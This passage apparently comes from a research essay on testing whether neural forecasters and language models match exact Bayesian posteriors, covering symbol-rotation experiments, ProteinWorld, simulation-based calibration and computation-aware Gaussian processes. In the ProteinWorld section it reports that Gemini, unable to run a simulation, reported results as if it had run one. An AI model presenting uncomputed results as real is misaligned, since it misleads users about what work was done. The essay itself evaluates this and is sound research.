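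Dalal and colleagues do not discuss calibration, but a forecaster that gives each of the 13 unused symbols a probability of 1/13 is perfectly calibrated. Exactly one of those symbols is correct in every game, so exactly 1/13 of the claims given that probability are true, whether or not the observed pairs fit a rotation.

| The three observed pairs | Exact reasoner's log score (bits) | Forecaster's log score (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
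|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a rotation | 0.056 | 3.70 | 3.64 |
| Do not fit a rotation | 3.70 | 3.70 | 0 |

When the pairs do not fit a rotation, the function must be an arbitrary bijection, and 1/13 is the exact posterior. When they do fit, almost all of the doubt comes from skipped arithmetic. The forecaster's record is the same in both rows, so splitting it by row would not expose the problem. A tester would have to identify the one symbol that the rotation predicts, which requires the addition that the forecaster skipped.

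### Networks trained on rotations

Dalal and colleagues trained transformers on freshly generated sequences of 15 input–output pairs from this family. In one version the labels were fixed, so the label for 5 always meant 5. In another, the labels changed meaning with every sequence, and a header listed them in their new order. The header was enough to determine the rotation, so the exact posterior was the same as with fixed labels, apart from the names of the symbols.

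| Parameters | Entropy error, fixed labels (bits) | Entropy error, reshuffled labels (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 million | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| 25 million | 0.008 | 1.20 |
| 152 million | 0.005 | 1.19 |
| 316 million | – | 1.17 |

The networks came close to the exact posterior when the labels were fixed, and larger networks came closer. When the labels were reshuffled, the networks failed, and making them 112 times larger barely helped. Training the 25-million-parameter network for more than three times as long made no difference.

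The networks that failed had learned to cross off used symbols, and apparently little else. We can check this by calculating the error of a forecaster that only crosses off symbols. If half the test functions were rotations, as in training, its average entropy error over the 15 predictions would be 1.275 bits, compared with 1.28 for the smallest network. The same calculation gives 1.78 bits for 32 symbols and 2.29 for 64, where the networks' errors were 1.84 and 2.30. A network did noticeably better than this forecaster only with 8 symbols, at 0.63 bits against 0.74. So the forecaster that answers 1/13 closely resembles the networks that failed.

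A network that had to translate a label into a number and then add to it was right only 18.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. A separate network learned to translate the labels with perfect accuracy, so reading the header was not the difficulty. The error was only 0.009 bits when the researchers shuffled the labels once and kept them that way for every sequence, so the arbitrariness of the labels was not the difficulty either.

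The researchers also tested the 25-million-parameter network with a false header and with no header. Its error was 1.55 bits in both cases, the same as with the correct header in that test. Without a header, nobody could tell which label comes next in the order, so after three pairs the 13 unused symbols really would be almost equally likely. Removing the header therefore changed the doubt from mostly logical to mostly empirical without changing the network's error.

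### Families where the match is close

Crossing off used symbols is the wrong method for rotations, but it gives the exact posterior for a simpler family of functions that Agarwal and colleagues had tested earlier. Each function in that family is an arbitrary bijection of 20 symbols, so all unused symbols are equally likely. A transformer with 2.7 million parameters had an average entropy error of 0.003 bits on 2,000 new functions from this family. It could not have memorised them, since they were drawn from more than two billion billion possible functions. But a network that had learned only to cross off used symbols would look like an exact Bayesian reasoner on this test and still be 3.64 bits from the exact posterior in the rotation example.

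Their second family is a better test of changing beliefs because the network has to keep revising its probabilities as symbols arrive. A hidden process jumps between five states and emits a symbol at each step, with probabilities given in a header. The network's entropy error was 0.000075 bits on sequences of the training length and 0.029 bits on sequences two and a half times as long, so it had learned a method that mostly carries over to longer sequences. However, in a comparison of network types, another transformer of about the same size had an error of 0.049 bits at the original length, so the very small error depends on details of the design.

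Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions, because different distributions can have the same entropy. For the hidden process, they report an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and an average total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute errors, of 0.018. These figures are not quite consistent, since by a standard inequality that KL divergence allows a total variation distance of at most 0.0074. But both are small, so the network was close to the exact posterior whichever is right.

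A small change to the family of functions can matter more than a large change to the network. Dalal and colleagues replaced the rotations with functions that swap symbols in pairs, so that if 3 becomes 8, then 8 becomes 3. Reshuffled labels no longer caused trouble, and the error was 0.009 bits. To recognise a swap, a network only has to detect that a symbol has appeared before. Attention is well suited to this because it is the part of a transformer that looks up earlier tokens.

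The researchers then made the arithmetic slightly harder by having the function multiply by one number and add another. With 17 symbols and fixed labels, the 2.8-million-parameter network's error was 1.11 bits, and a network nine times as large did no better. A transformer may still be able to learn this family, because the researchers had not tried the training schedule that sped up learning on rotations. But nobody could have predicted the failure from the 0.12-bit error on rotations.

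Trained networks can sometimes overcome reshuffled labels. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers on sequences drawn from 16 symbols. Each symbol stood for a pair of independent values, under a hidden code that changed with each sequence. The table shows how many bits per symbol each predictor lost, after 1,024 symbols, compared with one that knew the full process.

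| Predictor | Loss (bits per symbol) |
|---|---|
| Two-layer transformers | 0.134 and 0.143 |
| Exact reasoner that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Eight-layer transformers, trained for longer | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Exact reasoner that knows about the pairs, but not the code | 0.038 |

More layers and more training closed nearly all of the gap on the code, although they had barely helped on rotations. A tester who had stopped at two layers might have concluded that transformers cannot discover the code.

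*SelectPFN* (2026) reports steady improvement in a network that estimates the probability that each of several variables affects an outcome. Its average absolute error fell from 0.047 after 25,000 training steps to 0.037 after 100,000, and a larger network reached 0.028. Under the convergence assumption behind Scientist AI, error should fall in this way for every kind of query that is common enough in use. In the rotation experiment, however, error hardly fell over the range tested.

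### ProteinWorld

The networks so far had trained on the same family of problems they were tested on. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested general language models on problems about invented proteins. Each prompt in their test, ProteinWorld, gives a prior over the proteins, the probability of each measurement for each protein, and the results of some experiments. The model has to say how likely each protein is. The prompt contains everything that determines the exact posterior, so letting the model reason or run code adds computation but no evidence.

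In the easy version, a formula gives the exact posterior. In one example, four proteins are equally likely at first, and an experiment gives a reading of −1.47. Under the stated bell curves, the density at that reading is 0.354 for Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase and practically zero for the other two. The exact posterior for Xylocorein is therefore 0.354/0.366, or 0.967.

When it could not reason first, Gemma-4-31B, an open model, gave Xylocorein a probability of 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357. It favored the right protein, but the evidence left Nebulase a probability of only 3%. With reasoning, it wrote out the densities and gave Xylocorein 0.967.

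The full experiment used eight proteins and up to six measurements. When they answered without reasoning, all five models drifted far from the exact posterior after a few measurements. The three models that also had a reasoning mode came close to the exact posterior when reasoning was on. Most of the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or cases where a model ran out of tokens before it finished.

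In the hard version, the protein's properties depend on one another in complicated ways, and no formula gives the probability of a measurement. Filbry and colleagues estimated the exact posterior by simulation. The table gives one example for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Protein | Reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
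| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

With reasoning alone, Gemini set the problem up correctly, and its setup called for a simulation. It couldn't run one but reported results as if it had, and its answer was about 1.5 bits from the reference. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it used rough approximations and ruled out two proteins that should have had a combined probability of 0.42. Once it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and came within 0.014 of the reference for every protein. The same improvement appeared across the full set of hard problems.

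Unfinished computation therefore made Gemma underconfident on the easy problem and Gemini overconfident on the hard one. Comparing a single Gemini answer with the reference was enough to show its mistake, without anyone revealing which protein was in the sample.

The reference for the hard version is an estimate, so it can confirm a match only to within its own error. Filbry and colleagues attribute the small differences in the last column to sampling noise in both simulations. Gemini's program drew a million samples for each protein, so its share of the noise should be tiny. Most of the 0.014 difference for Luminase must then come from the reference, unless the program has a small error.

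### Does the forecaster know the prior?

An exact posterior depends on a prior, so a forecaster without access to the tester's prior can differ from the tester's exact posterior even if it skips no computation. This problem arose when Dalal and colleagues tested five general language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on their swapping task. The models' entropy errors ranged from 0.55 to 1.07 bits, compared with about 0.01 bits for the small networks trained on the task.

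The researchers told the models that the function was a bijection, but not that half the functions swapped symbols in pairs. A model that assigned equal probability to all bijections would correctly spread its probability evenly over the unused symbols. When three of the models reasoned step by step, they gave the correct symbol only 6–9% of the time, about as often as such a model would. The measurements were also rough, because the researchers could see only the five most likely tokens for some models and relied on 20 sampled answers for others. I would not treat these errors as an estimate of unfinished computation.

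The same problem affects a much larger test in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026). The researchers listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions in a tiny programming language and gave shorter programs a higher prior. They could then compute the exact posterior for any set of examples by adding up the weights of the programs that fit. Some language models answered up to 92% of the questions correctly. But in 45 of the 46 cases where the researchers could see a model's probabilities, those probabilities were further from the exact posterior than the probabilities from a predictor that treated every next keystroke as equally likely.

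The models were not given the prior or even the programming language, and Ozelim and Zenil say that the gap depends on both how well a model updates and its own prior over programs. To separate the two, a tester could state the full prior in the prompt, as Filbry and colleagues did.

A tester can also supply so much evidence that the prior hardly matters. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed seven language models up to 100 flips of a biased coin and asked for the probability of heads on the next flip. If every bias is equally likely at first, the exact answer is (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). After 75 heads in 100 flips, that is 0.745. A prior equivalent to having already seen 10 heads and 10 tails still gives 0.71, so an unusual prior would be a poor explanation for a forecast near 1. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones often moved too far towards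 0 or 1.

### How far a match carries

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 problems at random from a tractable family and finds no error above 0.1. The tester can then be 95% confident that the forecaster makes errors that large on fewer than 0.3% of the problems in that family. The test puts no limit on the forecaster's errors on problems outside the family, even very similar ones, as the step from adding to multiplying showed.

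Testers can calculate exact posteriors for the problem families used in these tests because those families have convenient structure, which a network may also be able to exploit. Exact inference is hard in general, so these tests under-represent the problems that leave the most computation unfinished.

Failures to match the exact posterior are more informative than matches. A network that gives 1/13 where the exact posterior is 0.996 has certainly left part of the computation unfinished, and it will probably also fail on a larger problem that contains the same step. A match shows only that the network has finished the computation in problems like those tested, or has found a shortcut that happens to work on them.

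A forecast close to the exact posterior can still be poor if the prior is wrong. Feder and Urbanke tested transformers trained on a fixed code by scrambling the symbols without warning. In one setting, a transformer lost 2.31 bits per symbol after 1,024 symbols, while an exact reasoner with the same outdated assumptions lost 2.30. The transformer's forecasts were poor even though it had almost nothing left to compute.

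For Scientist AI, the exact posterior depends on its whole training dataset, so nobody can calculate it for a question such as whether a new drug will cause harm. A tester could put ProteinWorld-style problems into the Predictor's context, with the prior and all the evidence stated. This would measure the limit that, according to Bengio and colleagues, compute places on the approximation, but only for fully specified problems. Much of the work of answering the drug question may go into deciding which facts and theories matter.

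### Harder problems with known answers

Testers can partly overcome these limits by making a family of problems harder in small steps and watching how the error grows. Researchers have done this with GFlowNets, one of the methods that Bengio and colleagues suggested for training Scientist AI. Given some data, the network estimates which variables influence which others. Each possible answer is a diagram of arrows with no loops. There are 25 such diagrams for three variables, 29,281 for five and about 3.8 million for six. GFlowNets are meant for problems with too many possible answers to list, but *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) explains that smaller problems are useful for checking their accuracy.

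In *GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022), every method came close to the exact posterior with three variables. With five, one competing method was much less accurate, while GFlowNets trained on a wider range of examples remained close. A test with only three variables would not have shown this difference. Even the five-variable results don't guarantee that GFlowNets would remain close with 20, because errors can jump suddenly, as they did with multiplication.

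*Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (2022) reports that a GFlowNet's probabilities correlated strongly with the exact ones and concludes that the approximation was very accurate, but correlation alone cannot establish this. A forecaster that gave 0.4 whenever the exact posterior was 0, and 0.6 whenever it was 1, would have a perfect correlation while hedging on every question.

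A tester can also use far more computation to make the reference than the forecaster has. The list of 86 million programs is one example. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) describes another, in which researchers ran a slow but trustworthy sampling method on hundreds of specialised chips so that others could check methods that need less computation against the results. Magnusson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 120 statistical models in *posteriordb*, with stored samples from their posteriors, for the same purpose. Anyone can reuse such a reference once it exists. References made by sampling closely approximate the exact posterior, so the tester needs to know their error.

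*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tests how well different methods generate typical examples of a language model's rare behaviour, such as swearing in reply to an ordinary request. The researchers collected 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts, so that a behaviour with a probability of one in 100,000 would turn up about 500 times. The responses that show the behaviour are exact samples from the distribution that a method using less compute should reproduce. The 21 tasks range from behaviours that occur about once in ten responses to those that occur about once in 100,000. No method they tried both used little compute and came close to the exact distribution, and many of the training methods' worst errors were on the rarest behaviours.

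A tester can sometimes create a hard problem from its answer with very little computation. For example, the tester could secretly choose two 300-digit primes, publish their product, and ask whether the tens digit of the smaller prime is odd. The product determines the answer, so the exact posterior is 0 or 1, and the tester knows which without factoring anything. No published method would let a forecaster with an ordinary computer find the primes in a reasonable time. The task is easy with much shorter primes, so the tester can gradually lengthen them and see at what length the forecasts revert to 0.5.

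This digit can also replace the digit of pi in choosing between an urn with 80% red balls and one with 20%. Mixing questions like this with questions about urns that are half red would test whether a forecaster answers 0.5 because of the evidence or because it could not do the factoring.

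## What can simulated data show when the exact posterior is out of reach?

Statisticians can use simulated data to check approximations to posteriors that nobody can compute. They draw a hidden parameter θ from the prior and simulate data *y* from it, so they know the true value of θ in every test.

Unlike the product of two primes, the data usually leave many values possible, and the tester knows only which one produced them. That value is still useful, because

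P(θ) × P(*y* | θ) = P(*y*) × P(θ | *y*).

Drawing a parameter from the prior and then simulating data from it gives the same joint distribution as drawing the data first and then the parameter from the exact posterior. Each simulation therefore gives the tester one random draw from the exact posterior, even if that posterior is impossible to compute.

### Simulation-based calibration

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, set out a procedure based on this fact:

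1. Draw a parameter θ from the prior.
2. Simulate data *y* from θ.
3. Give *y* to the algorithm, which returns *L* draws from its approximate posterior.
4. Count how many of those draws are below θ. This count is the rank of θ, a whole number from 0 to *L*.
5. Repeat many times and plot the ranks.

If the algorithm is exact, then for any given *y* the true value and the *L* draws are *L* + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, so the true value takes each rank among them with probability 1/(*L* + 1). The ranks cluster in the middle if the reported posteriors are too wide and pile up at both ends if they are too narrow. Talts and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of a simple linear regression and found from the ranks that variational inference, a fast approximation, badly underestimated the slope.

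A single simulation can easily mislead. Suppose an unknown mean μ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1), and *y* is μ plus normal noise with the same mean and variance. The exact posterior is then N(*y*/2, 1/2). If μ is 0 and *y* is 2.1, the true value lies 1.5 standard deviations from the posterior mean. A faulty program that set both variances to 10 would report the same mean with a variance of 5, and would seem to have done better.

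In simulation-based calibration, uniform ranks mean that 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time, and likewise at every other level. *How accurate are Bayes factor-based null hypothesis tests?* (2024) notes that ordinary calibration of the probabilities given to competing models is equivalent to one form of this test. Like ordinary calibration, simulation-based calibration cannot show whether a hedged probability comes from the evidence or from unfinished computation.

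### An algorithm that ignores the data

Suppose an algorithm ignores *y* and always returns *L* draws from the prior. The true value also came from the prior, so it and the *L* draws are *L* + 1 independent draws from one distribution. Every rank again has probability 1/(*L* + 1), and the algorithm passes the check. Ranking a function of the parameter, such as θ², does not help, because the *L* + 1 transformed values also share one distribution.

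For the normal mean, this algorithm reports N(0, 1) every time, with twice the correct variance. The share of its draws below μ approaches Φ(μ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0, 1). Since μ comes from N(0, 1), Φ(μ) is uniform between 0 and 1. This uniformity depends on the reported mean staying at 0. If the algorithm instead reported the correct mean, *y*/2, with a variance of 1, its ranks would cluster in the middle and it would fail.

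The same algorithm gives a probability of 0.5 that μ is positive. The exact posterior probability is Φ(*y*/√2), which is 0.92 when *y* is 2. Over many simulated datasets, this probability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the algorithm's Brier score of 0.25 consists of 0.167 irreducible loss and 0.083 grouping loss.

Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*. An algorithm that correctly computes the posterior from only part of the data passes every test that uses only the parameter and that part. With two observations of μ, for example, an algorithm that used only the first would return N(*y*₁/2, 1/2) instead of N((*y*₁ + *y*₂)/3, 1/3), and would pass every test based on μ and *y*₁ alone. The forecaster in world B, who used *k* and ignored *N*, is another example.

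### Ranking by a quantity that depends on the data

The algorithm that returns the prior passes because its errors cancel. The true mean is above the median of the reported draws 75% of the time when *y* is positive and 25% of the time when *y* is negative, which averages to 50%. A tester can prevent the cancellation by ranking μ when *y* is positive and −μ when it is negative. The true value is then above the median 75% of the time overall. Multicalibration similarly exposes errors that cancel across groups of questions.

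Modrák and colleagues recommend ranking by the likelihood, P(*y* | θ), as a general-purpose check. For the normal mean, values closer to *y* have a higher likelihood. The true mean differs from *y* by noise with variance 1, whereas the difference between *y* and an unrelated draw from the prior has variance 3. The true mean is therefore closer to *y* than such a draw about 70% of the time, but it would be closer than a draw from the exact posterior only half the time.

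They also prove that the ratio of the exact posterior density to the density the algorithm reports would expose any error. A tester normally cannot calculate this ratio, because the exact posterior is unknown. But if the algorithm returns the prior, the ratio equals P(*y* | θ)/P(*y*) by Bayes' rule. P(*y*) is the same for all the values in a ranking, so ranking them by the likelihood, P(*y* | θ), gives the same order as ranking them by the ratio.

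In their experiments with a two-dimensional normal mean, a check on the likelihood needed only a handful of simulations to detect an algorithm that returned the prior. When the algorithm ignored one of three observations, detecting the error reliably took about 20 simulations. When it ignored one of 20, the likelihood of all the data showed only a small discrepancy even after 1,000 simulations. The likelihood of the ignored observation alone revealed the error much sooner, but a tester would have to think to check it.

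Ranking by the likelihood can also expose errors in how parameters vary together. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which uses simulation-based calibration to check a statistical model of language models' decisions, warns that ranking each parameter separately can miss such errors. But in another of Modrák and colleagues' examples, where a program had a wrong exponent in one formula, ranking by the prior density revealed the error much faster than ranking by the likelihood did.

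### Classifiers and coverage tests

A tester can train a classifier to find a quantity instead of choosing one. In *Discriminative Calibration*, Yao and Domke (2023) pair each simulated dataset with its true parameter and with the algorithm's draws, then train a classifier to tell the two kinds of pairs apart. If the algorithm is exact, no classifier can do better than guessing. Otherwise, the best possible classifier's gain in log score over guessing measures the distance between the reported and exact posteriors, and any weaker classifier gives a lower bound on that distance.

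The classifier needs the data, because it cannot detect an algorithm that returns the prior if it is given only the parameters or only their ranks. For the normal mean, when a classifier is given *y*, the true mean and one draw from the prior, its best strategy is to pick the value closer to *y* as the true mean, which is right about 70% of the time.

Yao and Domke applied the method to neural networks that infer 14 cosmological parameters from the way galaxies cluster. On the most detailed data, the estimated distance was 0.068 for the best single network and 0.035 for an ensemble of five, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 0.69 means no overlap. The networks were underconfident about how concentrated galaxies are, so some of the uncertainty in their estimates of that parameter came from the approximation and not from the data.

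Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, use distances instead. For each dataset, they choose a reference point and record the share of the algorithm's draws that lie closer to that point than the true parameter does. If the algorithm is exact, this share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across datasets. Conversely, they prove that for continuous posteriors, an algorithm is exact if the share is uniform under every rule that chooses the reference point from the data.

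They tried this on an estimator that returned the prior even though each dataset held 50 precise observations. The estimator passed when they chose the reference points without looking at the data, and failed when they placed the points near the first observation. In the example with one observation, a reference point at *y* gives the same ordering as the likelihood.

### An upper bound on the error

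These tests can reveal an error or bound it from below. In *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016) obtain an upper bound on the error for algorithms that move in small steps from a prior draw to an approximate posterior draw. Such an algorithm also produces an estimate of log P(*y*) that is too low on average. Running the steps backwards from an exact posterior draw produces an estimate that is too high on average. On simulated data, the true parameter is such a draw.

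Let *p* be the exact posterior and *q* the distribution of the algorithm's final draws, and let KL(*p*, *q*) be the KL divergence averaged over *p*. Then

average forward estimate ≤ log P(*y*) − KL(*q*, *p*),

average backward estimate ≥ log P(*y*) + KL(*p*, *q*).

The average gap between the two estimates is therefore at least KL(*p*, *q*) + KL(*q*, *p*), so a small average gap shows that the algorithm's output distribution is close to the exact posterior.

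In the simplest case, the algorithm takes no steps and returns its draw from the prior. The forward estimate is then the log-likelihood of that draw, and the backward estimate is the log-likelihood of the true parameter. In the normal-mean example, each log-likelihood is a constant minus half the squared distance between the parameter and *y*. Half the squared distance averages 1.5 for the prior draw and 0.5 for the true parameter, so the average gap between the estimates is 1 nat, which here equals the true sum of the two divergences. With enough steps, both estimates approach log P(*y*) and the gap closes.

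Grosse and colleagues checked the bound on three small problems where they could also calculate the true sum.

| Problem, with 1,000 intermediate distributions | True sum (nats) | Upper bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, easy to explore | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| Random, hard to explore | 1.84 | 2.31 |
| Four regions separated by a barrier | 1.09 | 1.18 |

The bound was more than ten times too high on the easy problem, but still low enough to show that the algorithm was working well.

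The guarantee holds only for simulated data, and only for algorithms whose steps the tester can run in reverse. A language model does not produce its forecasts through such steps. For real data, Grosse and colleagues suggest, as a heuristic, simulating datasets that resemble the real one and checking that the forward runs behave similarly on both.

### Checking the inference for one dataset

Simulation-based calibration averages over all the datasets that the prior makes plausible, but an analyst usually wants to know whether the algorithm works on the data actually collected. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) therefore start from the real data in *Posterior SBC*. They draw a parameter from the algorithm's posterior and use it to simulate new data. They then run the algorithm on the real and simulated data together and rank the parameter among the resulting draws.

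Säilynoja and colleagues fitted a model of 50 groups of observations using two mathematically equivalent formulas. Ordinary simulation-based calibration detected no problem with either after 500 simulations. The new test showed that one formula gave biased results on one dataset and the other gave biased results on a second. The researchers also tested neural networks that use people's choices and brain activity to estimate how they make decisions. One network passed the ordinary test, but it was badly calibrated on two real datasets when estimating the average time people take to process what they see.

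*GenSBI* (2026), a software package, includes another test for a single dataset. The test trains a classifier on many simulations, much as Yao and Domke do, and then applies it to draws for the observation of interest.

Säilynoja and colleagues say that passing their test is necessary but not sufficient for trusting the results. An algorithm that always returns the prior passes if the tester ranks only the parameters. Ranking by the likelihood, which they also do, would detect this failure.

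A missing theory is harder to detect. In the earlier example, a network that had never tried theory C divided all the probability between A and B, although C was by far the most probable. The test would draw only A or B as the truth, so a network that updated correctly between those two would pass, whatever quantity was checked. Ordinary simulation-based calibration would sometimes draw C from the prior, and the tester would then see that C never appeared among the network's draws.

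Another package, *BayesFlow 2* (2026), reports calibration together with posterior contraction, which measures how much narrower the reported posterior is than the prior. Contraction is zero both for an algorithm that returns the prior and for an exact algorithm given uninformative data, so it has the same limitation as Murphy's resolution term.

### What carries over to a general forecaster

All these methods need a model that the tester can simulate from. To test a language model, the tester could describe an epidemic model in the prompt, add simulated case counts, and ask about the hidden infection rate. Nobody would have to compute the exact posterior, so the tester could use more complicated models than the tractable families. A pass would again apply only to similar problems.

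A forecaster that answers only yes-or-no questions is harder to test. The likelihood of a specific infection rate may be easy to calculate, but the likelihood of "the rate is above 0.3" is an average over every rate above 0.3 and over anything else the model leaves unknown. If the tester could calculate the likelihoods of both "yes" and "no", Bayes' rule would give the exact posterior, which is out of reach here. The tester can avoid this problem by asking the forecaster for draws of all the unknowns and checking each draw separately. Checking a proposed pair of primes, for instance, takes one multiplication.

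Repeated outcomes would also help, but each simulated dataset comes with only one exact posterior draw. To get a second draw for the same data, the tester would have to sample from the exact posterior.

Scientist AI is harder to test because its Predictor learns from one enormous dataset. To fully test how well the Predictor approximates the posterior given that dataset, researchers would have to simulate many such datasets and train a new Predictor on each. A ProteinWorld-style test takes far less compute, but it checks only how a trained Predictor uses evidence in its context.

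Modrák and colleagues acknowledge that no finite set of quantities can rule out every error. In their experience, the errors that a few well-chosen quantities fail to detect are contrived and unlikely to come from an accidental bug. This is less reassuring for a trained forecaster, because training encourages a network to give the average answer for all the cases it cannot tell apart. Such a network passes every test based only on the answer and the features it has computed. To detect the error, the tester needs a quantity that depends on something the network has missed.

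## Can a forecaster report how much of its doubt is unfinished computation?

A forecaster could save testers much of this work by estimating, with each probability, how much of its doubt more computation would remove. Some statistical algorithms already account for their own unfinished computation. A tester could ask a general forecaster for this estimate directly, or try to read it from the network's internal activity.

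### Adding unfinished computation to the variance

Gaussian process regression estimates an unknown function, such as the temperature across a map, from noisy measurements. Under its prior, the function's values at any set of points are jointly normal, and a formula gives the exact posterior mean and variance at every point. The formula requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for each measurement, so ten times as many measurements require about a thousand times as much computation.

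Most approximations do less work and then treat the result as if it were exact. Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, instead add variance to cover the work they skip. At each step, their algorithm, IterGP, takes one weighted sum of the measurements and updates as though those sums were all it had seen. After *i* steps, the variance it reports at a point *x* is

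k(x, x) − k(x, X) C_i k(X, x) = [k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x)] + [k(x, X) (K⁻¹ − C_i) k(X, x)].

Here k is the prior covariance, X is the set of measured points, K is the covariance matrix of the measurements, and C_i is the algorithm's current approximation to K⁻¹. The first bracket is the variance of the exact posterior, or the empirical uncertainty, and the second is the computational uncertainty. With *n* measurements, C_i equals K⁻¹ after *n* steps, provided each weighted sum adds something new, so the second bracket shrinks to zero.

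Suppose nine instruments measure the same unknown quantity. Its prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and each instrument adds independent noise with variance 1. If IterGP takes in one reading per step, it reports a variance of 1/(*i* + 1) after *i* steps.

| Steps | Reported variance | Exact posterior's variance | Computational part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
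| 3 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

If the first reading is 0.6 and all nine average 0.6, the probability that the quantity is positive rises from 0.66 after one step to 0.96 after nine. The order of work also matters, because adding up all nine readings in the first step would reduce the variance to 0.1 in that step, since their total contains all the relevant information in the readings.

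If the algorithm chooses its weights without using the measurements, the computational part equals the average squared distance between its current mean and the exact posterior mean, which makes it the counterpart of grouping loss for a numerical forecast. It also requires no separate prior about arithmetic, because the prior for the function already implies how far the unread measurements could move the answer. Garber's theory, by contrast, put almost no constraints on the probabilities of unproved entailments.

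Wenger and colleagues used benchmark datasets with about 5,000 to 57,000 training points to compare IterGP with SVGP, a popular approximation that summarises the data through a small set of chosen points. IterGP predicted better from the same chosen points, even though the researchers had tuned the prior's settings for SVGP. It also took more computation, because the work in each step grows with the square of the number of training points. The results show that the total variance is useful for prediction, but not whether the computational part is the right size.

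In *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*, Wenger, Wu and colleagues (2024) made the amount of computation grow only in proportion to the number of measurements. They trained a model on 1.8 million measurements in under five hours on one GPU. For fixed settings of the prior, the reported variance never falls below the exact posterior's. That guarantee does not cover mistakes in choosing the settings, and the method cannot yet learn from yes-or-no outcomes.

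*Computation-Aware Learning for Stable Control with Gaussian Process* (Cao, Capone and colleagues, 2024) applies the same variance to small drones with weak processors. A controller that leaves out the part of the variance due to unfinished computation can overestimate the range of conditions from which the drone will return to stable flight.

### When the reported doubt is too large

The most common version of IterGP chooses its weighted sums by the conjugate gradient method, which converges quickly because it uses the measurements to decide what to compute next. The variance formula assumes that this choice does not depend on the measurements. The sums therefore provide more information than the formula accounts for, and the reported variance is too large.

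Hegde, Adil and Cockayne (2024), in *Calibrated Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*, used simulation-based calibration to test versions of the method, stopping each after five steps and running 1,000 simulations. The conjugate gradient version failed because its ranks clustered in the middle (p = 0.0084). A version based on an older method, Gauss–Seidel iteration, passed (p = 0.67), as did one that used random weights (p = 0.68). Gauss–Seidel was also more accurate in the early steps, but conjugate gradients became more accurate later.

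Hegde, Pförtner and Cockayne (2026), in *Affine Tracing*, prove that a large class of step-by-step solvers is calibrated in this sense. In this class, each step is a fixed linear operation plus a constant and leaves the correct solution unchanged. The class excludes the conjugate gradient method. They also describe a trade-off among existing methods, in which fast solvers tend to misstate their uncertainty and calibrated ones tend to be slow.

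Calibration is still a weak requirement here, because the algorithm would also pass before its first step, when it only reports the prior.

A more basic obstacle to using IterGP as a separate report is that dividing its total variance into two parts generally requires the inversion that the algorithm was meant to avoid. The total takes little compute because K⁻¹ cancels when the two brackets are added, but either bracket alone contains K⁻¹. A user who sees a variance of 0.25 knows that it allows for unfinished computation, but not how much of it is unfinished computation. Running more steps gives a lower bound on the computational part of the earlier variance. In the example with nine instruments, the variance fell from 0.5 to 0.25, so at least 0.25 of the earlier variance was computational. The true figure was 0.4.

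### Asking about the exact posterior

Scientist AI's Predictor has no such formula, but a user could ask it about the number it approximates. For a given prior and dataset, the exact posterior P_n(*y* | *x*) is fixed, so "P_n(*y* | *x*) is below 0.55" is a mathematical claim that is either true or false. Bengio and colleagues point out that this holds even when *y* is about something nobody can observe, such as a person's intentions. If the Predictor gives the claim a probability between 0 and 1, that uncertainty therefore comes from limited computation.

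Suppose two Predictors both give *y* a probability of 0.5. The first assigns probability 1 to P_n lying between 0.45 and 0.55. The second assigns probability 0.5 to P_n being below 0.05 and 0.5 to it being above 0.95.

| Statement | First Predictor | Second Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| *y* is true | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P_n is below 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 |
| P_n is below 0.45 | 0 | 0.5 |
| P_n is below 0.55 | 1 | 0.5 |
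| P_n is below 0.95 | 1 | 0.5 |

If a Predictor's answers are consistent, its probabilities for the possible values of P_n must average to its answer Q for *y*. Its expected Brier score then divides as before:

Q(1 − Q) = E[P_n(1 − P_n)] + Var(P_n),

where the average and the variance use the Predictor's own probabilities for the value of P_n. The left side is 0.25 for both Predictors. For the first, P_n is never more than 0.05 from 0.5, so the variance is at most 0.0025 and nearly all the reported doubt is empirical. For the second, P_n is at least 0.45 from 0.5, so at least 0.2025 of the 0.25 is logical.

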